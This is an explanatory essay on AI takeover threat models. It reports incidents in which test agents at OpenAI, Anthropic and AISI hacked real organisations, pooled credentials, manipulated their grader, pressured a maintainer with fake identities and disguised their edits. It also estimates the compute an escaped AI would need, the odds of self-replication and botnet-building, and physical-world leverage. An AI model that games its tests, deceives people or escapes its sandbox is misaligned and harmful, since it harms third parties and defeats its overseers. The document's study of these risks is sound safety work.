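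The agents worked together but also got in one another's way. Some looked for credentials and others for security flaws, and some neglected their own tasks to gather access that might help the group. One agent held back because it judged the next step unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data.

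OpenAI was best placed to notice what its agents were doing, but it noticed late. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July security response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported that a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed, and that its public models had not been tampered with. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*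 (2026).

OpenAI then asked outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents for this, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm this. They also looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they can say little about how the behaviour began in May.

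Cotra was surprised by how much attention the agents gave to the scoring system. Even after they had the answers, they kept coordinating, now to understand and manipulate the program that would grade them and might catch them cheating. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. According to OpenAI, many agents had read about an extra check in the public version of the test and kept hacking to satisfy it. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

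### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

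The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

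In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had changed its view by September, and now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. By then it had found a fourth incident, a single run from January, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts had turned up no others as severe. Its researchers had also rerun parts of the original transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped in the original run by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

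The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. Seven models attempted hacking exercises in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but IST's analysis gives a total of 17.

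In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it. Veiga reports that Meta disclosed a comparable case in early August.

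### Failures of test security or a preview of takeover?

Poor test security explains much of this. IST found the same three conditions in all the incidents it examined: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. The models were also following instructions to hack something. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, wrote that it was the institute that had "accidentally attacked other companies". One contractor built all four tests in which Claude models got out, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

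The tasks contributed to the agents' rule-breaking. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions, which led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had named the networks its agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, had never told them how they could use the open internet. Impossible tasks can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because in some runs agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

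If this reading is right, ordinary precautions should help a great deal, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. It also calculated that its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. AISI paused its riskiest tests. By October it had resumed most testing with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

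The security explanation fits some of the incidents better than others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the internet was open by mistake in Anthropic's case and by design in AISI's, so those models began with access that people had given them. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found a way out, and they found another after the security team repaired the service. These agents got access by themselves, which is the part of the "state of vulnerability" that careful permissions cannot prevent. Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if their motives are the same, they will look just as hard for holes.

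OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents collected credentials, pooled their work and, in AISI's tests, deceived people. These actions resemble the early and middle steps of several takeover paths. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their final goal, because resources are useful for almost anything. Some of OpenAI's agents did roughly this when they gathered access for the group beyond what their own tasks required, though they had started out only trying to pass a test.

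But none of the investigations found an AI trying to gain lasting power. IST concluded that the agents were focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to complete them, and not on any broader goal. Anthropic found that its models never tried to coordinate with other agents, conceal their actions or copy themselves elsewhere. An agent whose goal ends with the test has little reason to keep what it has gained. The lack of a longer-term goal is the biggest difference between the incidents and a takeover, though that difference may shrink as companies give agents open-ended work that lasts for months.

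It is less reassuring that the incidents all happened in testing. Developers run their newest models internally before anyone else has them, and they often switch safeguards off to measure what the models can do. These conditions are realistic for an AI that starts inside its developer's computers, and AISI draws much the same lesson about agents in internal research settings. The incidents are weaker evidence about an AI that holds authority in an ordinary business, because it would normally run with safeguards on. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters detect hacking, and an agent that already controlled part of a power grid could do damage without hacking anything.

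It is also unclear whether newer models are less inclined to behave this way. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. The reason could be better training, or it could be that the models recognise tests more often, in which case the lower figure would be a poor guide to how they behave outside tests.

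## How much computing power would an uncontrolled AI need, and could it be cut off?

An AI that escaped its developer's network would still have to run on somebody's hardware. The amount of computing power it needed would affect where it could hide, how much it could do at once, and whether people could stop it by switching machines off.

### Training a model and running it

A developer trains each version of a model once, and training can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, produces text or actions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used for training, but each additional copy needs more hardware for as long as it runs.

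The compute needed to train a model limits who can make one. An AI that has escaped with its weights needs no more training compute unless it tries to improve itself, but the compute available to run it limits how many copies can work at once.

The number of copies could matter a lot. As the 2024 forum post *Counting AGIs* points out, if human-level AI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would look almost the same just after its invention as it did before. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

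Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the number of AI copies would be large from the start. His Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being cleverer than people.

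The argument assumes that the developer still has the chips after training. If it rented them, it would have to pay again to use them. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist also doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, or that these workers would be useful outside certain sectors. The critic still finds a takeover plausible, and doesn't think this depends on such large numbers.

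### Counting the copies

A rough formula gives the number of copies that a stock of hardware can run:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. If a model has 10¹¹ (100 billion) active parameters and produces 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, one copy needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second. Hardware that delivers 10²¹ operations a second could run 10⁸ (100 million) copies, and a single chip that delivers 10¹⁵ could run about 100.

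Karnofsky's total depends heavily on the size of the training run. The largest run in the public figures of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the same formula, that many operations would run about 1.6 million copies of the example model for a year. That is still about five times the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027*, but far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million.

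Real chips also fall well short of the formula because they spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip that did useful work 30% of the time would run 30 copies instead of 100. Memory is often the tighter limit. The chip has to read the active weights from memory to produce each token. It can use one reading for many copies at once, but each copy needs additional memory for the text it is working on, which can exceed 100,000 tokens for a coding agent. The chip can therefore add copies only until its memory is full.

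The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the combined effect. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), it replayed recorded coding sessions with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and added agents until the system became too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents for each of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips and 1.4 for each older H200. The H200 calculates about as fast as its predecessor, the H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates at 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, an H200 should in theory run nearly 200 copies of the example model.

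The comparison is somewhat unfair to the H200. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and expects more room to improve it. The GB300 result also comes from a rack of 72 linked chips, and a few stolen chips would probably do worse.

The table applies the two measured rates to groups of different sizes. The smallest has about as many agents as the group that attacked Hugging Face, roughly 700 according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026). The rent assumes $5 per chip per hour, a round number for illustration.

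| Agents running at once | GB300 chips | H200 chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | about 12 | 500 | $1,500 to $60,000 |
| 300,000 | about 5,200 | about 214,000 | $0.6 million to $26 million |
| 1 million | about 17,000 | about 714,000 | $2 million to $86 million |
| 100 million | about 1.7 million | about 71 million | $210 million to $8.6 billion |

The strongest closed models need more computing power. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware manufactured from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models. The paper's figures for working hours imply a difference of roughly 10 to 60 times, so a group of top models would need far more chips than the table shows. However, an AI with no customers waiting for answers could fit more copies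 on each chip by running them slowly.

### The world's chips and who could switch them off

Chips differ in speed, so researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, and warns that performance in use can differ from the specification. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 60 of the largest AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million, though the count includes some sites still under construction.

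The stock of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which looks about right so far.

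A few organisations could switch off most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. If a takeover required a large share of the world's chips, five companies and one or two governments would be in a strong position to stop it.

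But a million agents on GB300 chips would need well under 1% of the total. Much of the world's compute is also outside the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The big owners rent chips to many customers, and an AI renting through a front company would look like one of them. Large amounts of hardware can also go untracked. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, that is on the order of 100,000 chips.

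Karnofsky expected people to object that they could just unplug the servers. He agreed that this would make a takeover harder, but thought AI systems would find somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent servers and property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. Such a base would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not recognise it as a threat. Deploying AI slowly would not remove the problem, because anyone with money can rent hardware.

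This reply works best while nobody has noticed the takeover attempt. Karnofsky accepts that if the attempt became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most servers are, so the AI systems in his scenario need a safe base before that happens. He also assumes that AI systems around the world cooperate, including the ones people would turn to for help. Without that cooperation, an AI would have to hide from defenders with much more compute. It would also be looking for hardware in a tight market. Epoch AI's June edition of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. An AI would have to outbid paying customers or take chips from people who would soon notice the loss.

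### Why home computers are a poor substitute

An AI that couldn't get into data centres might try to run on hijacked home devices. There are billions of these, but their limited memory would make this difficult. At one byte per parameter, the example model's active weights alone take up 100 gigabytes, which is several times the memory of a typical home computer and far more than that of a router or a camera.

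Splitting the model across ten home computers would get around the memory limit but make the model very slow. Each token depends on the one before it and has to pass through all ten parts in order. If each transfer over the internet took 30 milliseconds, a token would take at least 0.3 seconds, or about 3 tokens a second instead of 50. Working on many tasks at once would use the machines more fully without speeding up any single task. The model would also stop running whenever one of the ten computers went offline.

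Hijacked devices could still help an AI that ran elsewhere, for example by hiding the source of its traffic. The memory limit will matter less over time, because some smaller models already run on a good gaming computer and small models keep improving.

### Falling requirements

All these numbers reflect the hardware and software available at one time. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* explains that researchers measure software progress by tracking how fast the abilities of leading models rise, then using data on training compute to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to train a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years and 5 × 10²³ in three.

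Recent disclosures from Anthropic support the same conclusion. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes this figure to the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

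The effects of better methods and more chips multiply. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year while the world's stock grows 2.5 times, the share of the stock needed to train a model with that ability falls about fifteenfold a year. The compute needed to run models is falling too, though not necessarily at the same rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as the raw speed of its chips, which grew 2.6 times.

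Whether this trend makes a takeover easier depends on what an AI would have to beat. If a fixed level of ability is enough, such as being able to break into most of today's servers, the compute needed will keep shrinking until it is very hard to police. If the AI has to outdo defenders who use the latest models, the trend gives it no advantage, because the defenders benefit equally. An escaped copy with a few thousand chips would then fall further behind each year, unless it could improve itself with much less compute than its former developer has.

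### Can models get hardware and copy themselves?

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests models on 20 groups of tasks covering four things a self-copying AI would have to do: obtain money and servers, get hold of its weights, install itself on new machines and keep running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of about 60% for the best models, up from 5% in 2023. Palisade Research's figure of 81% covers only breaking into machines and installing copies.

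These scores are hard to turn into a probability of escape because RepliBench tests each step separately, partly in simulated environments, and an AI would have to complete all of them. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 75%. But attempts by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, since an identity check that stops one copy will probably stop the rest, and a failed attempt might alert somebody.

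The tests also measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try. A model that succeeded would only have started to spread. To spread further, it would have to find machines with enough memory to run it, whereas a computer worm can run on almost any machine it infects.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a takeover of "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months, basing this on the attack on Hugging Face. That attack did little damage, but he worried that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could build a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was one of his reasons for proposing that companies slow development.

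Several security specialists disagreed within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would actually happen.

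The internet's variety is a strong argument against the forecast's literal wording but a weaker one against its damage figure. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. An accident in July 2024 came close to demonstrating this, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines.

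Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that an AI swarm needs a model and chips to run it on, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going because its software runs on the hijacked devices. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off. If it uses an open model, somebody has to pay for the hardware. Lee said that either way, there is a clear means of control that has never existed for botnets.

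The need for computing power would constrain a large group of agents more than a small one. By the rough figures in the table, running 700 agents on an open model would cost $1,500 to $60,000 a day, which a criminal group could afford, while running a million would cost millions of dollars a day. Lee's two cases also leave out agents that run on their own developer's hardware without permission, as OpenAI's agents might have done once they had administrator access to a research cluster.

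Cutting off the model also wouldn't necessarily end the botnet. Agents could build one from ordinary malicious software, which would keep running on infected devices after the agents stopped. The botnet could no longer adapt, and defenders could then clean it up as they have others. So Lee's leash is probably real, but it limits how long a botnet could stay ahead of defenders more than how far it could spread at first.

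### What would settle the dispute

The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as taking over the internet. One possible definition is controlling a set share of connected devices for a month while defenders try to regain them. They could then test parts of the forecast in closed networks. The most informative test would be whether a swarm could keep operating on only the hardware it had obtained itself after its developer cut off its model access. It would also help to measure how many agent-hours it takes to break into each new type of system. If that number stays high, the internet's variety protects it, but Dhamani's objection becomes much weaker if the number falls quickly.

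Since September, Bogaart and colleagues have reported a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. No provider can cut off a model that people run on their own hardware, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. Still, the test covered only one program, and keeping control of a machine takes much more than a working attack on its browser.

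AI capabilities have also continued to rise, as Amodei assumed they would. According to 凤凰网, an internal Anthropic model from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. By early December 2026, no swarm had built anything like the botnet he described, but the period he named runs from March to September 2027. Even if no such botnet appears by then, that won't refute his forecast, which was only that a swarm would be able to build one.

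## Could an AI prevail without control of the physical world?

Even a swarm of AIs that controlled the whole internet for months would depend on power stations that people operate and chips that people manufacture. Whether that rules out a takeover depends on how much control of the physical world the AIs need. They may need only enough to harm people or threaten them credibly, or they may need to be self-sufficient, able to maintain and expand their own hardware and power supply without human labour.

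If robots can't run a chip factory, AI systems can't do without people, but they might still be able to rule them. Most rulers have depended on the people they ruled. In 1900 fewer than 200,000 British people lived in India among nearly 300 million Indians, and the British governed with the help of Indian soldiers, clerks and tax collectors. Such rule becomes much harder when enough people stop cooperating.

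### Ways to reach the physical world

Software controls much of the equipment behind power, water and transport. An AI that got into it, by hacking or with permission, could stop services that people miss within hours, and RAND has built a crisis exercise around such a scenario. This kind of disruption can give an attacker strong leverage. In May 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down and paid about $4.4 million within a day. But staff began restarting it within a week. An AI that caused a long blackout would also lose its own data centres once their backup generators ran out of fuel, a problem the criminals didn't face.

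People are the most flexible way for an AI to act offline, since they can do almost any physical job that a machine can't. An AI could pay, persuade or threaten them, and many would never need to know who had hired them. Secrecy would be hard to keep on a large scale, though. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a suspicious request, an AI that approached a thousand people would have about a 63% chance of being reported at least once. People can also refuse, as a software maintainer did in AISI's tests when an agent used fake identities to apply pressure.

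An AI could gain leverage from weapons without firing them. It might deceive the people authorised to use them, break into the systems that control them, or be given command of them by an army that wanted faster decisions. But people still fuel, load and repair most weapons, and an army that discovered the AI's attempt to take control could attack the data centres it runs on.

Robots could in principle remove the need for human helpers. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count driverless cars, drones and household machines as robots, and warn that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In their example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads and railways. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of America's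 container shipping capacity. Repairs might also be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who know how to do them.

Vermeer and colleagues focus mainly on hostile states and criminals, but they include misaligned AI among the possible attackers. The robots in their example need to do much less than robots that could sustain an AI without human help. A car can block a road, and a drone can crash into a tank, but neither can repair a transformer. The machines that could do the most harm soonest are therefore of little use for keeping an AI running afterwards.

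### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer also led a RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

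Some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need a way to reach them.

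Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. To release them deliberately, which the study calls malicious geoengineering, an AI would have to organise production on that scale and evade international monitoring.

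Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible. It would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed

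The team believes the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The list is more persuasive for a deliberate campaign than for extinction in general. In Critch's production web, for instance, automated companies use up farmland, water and oxygen without anyone aiming to kill people. The companies would still need the fourth item, because their factories have to keep running as people die.

To take over, an AI would not need to aim for extinction or be able to carry on without people, and people working for it could operate many of the physical systems. Its ability to win help and avoid discovery would then matter most. RAND's findings on nuclear war offer little reassurance about takeover, because a threat to launch can be effective even if a launch would leave millions of survivors.

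### The dispute over RAND's method

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objected that Vermeer's team had fixed the list of methods in advance. The team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. In the Observatory's view, the team had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than itself.

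The Observatory's second objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The Observatory also doubts the study's assumption that spreading pathogens would require generally capable robots, because an AI could hire people to do it or trick them into it.

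No reply from RAND appears in the discussion under the article, but one reader defended the study. The reader argued that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a strategy RAND had overlooked. The reader also argued that RAND had chosen to study extinction, so critics who faulted the study for neglecting loss of control were unfairly changing the standard. Another participant answered that extinction and loss of control can't be separated so neatly, since whoever controls a population can make part of it kill the rest, and would have no need to hurry.

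The first objection shows that the study cannot establish an upper limit on the risk. Ruling out one method is only weak evidence about the others, and any method the team missed could only add to the danger. But the objection doesn't show that such a method exists, and the reader was right to ask for an example. The study is most useful as a test of particular mechanisms, and its result on nuclear war was fairly clear.

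The Rotterdam comparison supports the general point about conquest better than it supports the figure of 0.01%. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of the country and threatened to bomb another city. An AI that could cause one disaster but not repeat it, or could not enforce its orders afterwards, would be in a much weaker position than that army. To enforce its orders, it would need soldiers, police or machines that obeyed it, and people still do most of that work.

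### Why an AI might keep people alive

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who studied OpenAI's agents, made the self-sufficiency argument in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen if every human suddenly died. Today's AI systems would stop when the power failed, but a self-sufficient population of AIs, together with its chips, power supply, factories and robots, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

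To avoid this, machines would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. An AI could understand every step and still not be self-sufficient if people had never installed the robots to do the work. Cotra's milestone therefore depends on how widely companies automate as well as on what AI can do.

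Misaligned AIs that killed everybody before reaching this point would also destroy themselves, so they would have reason to keep people working if they wanted to continue existing or had any goal that required it. Cotra still finds it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while people did essential physical work. A takeover might therefore come years before any extinction, or the AIs might stay cooperative until they had enough robots to do without people.

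The argument is less reassuring than it may seem. It doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival or one that overestimates how well its robots can cope. Even an AI that does need people has a reason to protect only the ones it needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, less than 1% of humanity. The true number is probably higher because those workers need farmers, doctors and builders, but an AI's self-interest still might not extend to everyone else.

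Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how many people it requires over time. If an AI needed only a few thousand, it might manage with a small group of defectors or people it had coerced. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low without a complete set of human-like robots, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the other 1%.

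Cotra and Lee disagree more sharply about when AI could become fully self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain an economy without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Yet even Lee expects that an AI could run a society of willing people, who would wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

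### Better control, unproven machines

These forecasts differ partly because of disagreement about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that they mainly lack good enough control systems, or "brains". Lee points to their bodies as the limit. Human hands have dense touch sensors and fine control, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Sidewalk delivery robots have also spread far more slowly than he expected, even though they worked well six years ago.

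Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra here. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Amputees do farm work and weld with simple two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Machines can evidently do skilled work when a competent mind controls them. But organisations mostly paid for remote control in places where people couldn't go, so these examples don't show that robots would be cheap and durable enough to replace ordinary workers.

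Giving different AI models the same simulated robot is one way to test control separately from hardware. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test, in which general-purpose language models operate a humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

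Tests on real robots suggest that AI models' ability to control them is improving very quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with two-armed robots on 16 tasks, repeating each 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for OpenAI's previous model two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar jump across several benchmarks. The best system now succeeds at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. In the year before that, the share had grown by only eight percentage points. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots.

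The highest success rate, 96%, comes from a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Humanoid robots at plants in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long they took or whether the robots kept pace with the line. If each bracket were one attempt and a robot handled one a minute, 96% would mean a mistake about every 25 minutes.

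The same model's results on other tasks are uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous system had failed completely at the toolbox and sweeping tasks.

These results support Cotra's view of the bottleneck, since much of the improvement came from new models without new robot hands. They provide little evidence about Lee's main worry, because none of the published figures covers how long a robot lasts, what repairs cost or whether it can fix another robot. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An AI that lost its human workforce today could not keep a power grid running with robots like these.

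### From 100,000 robots to a billion

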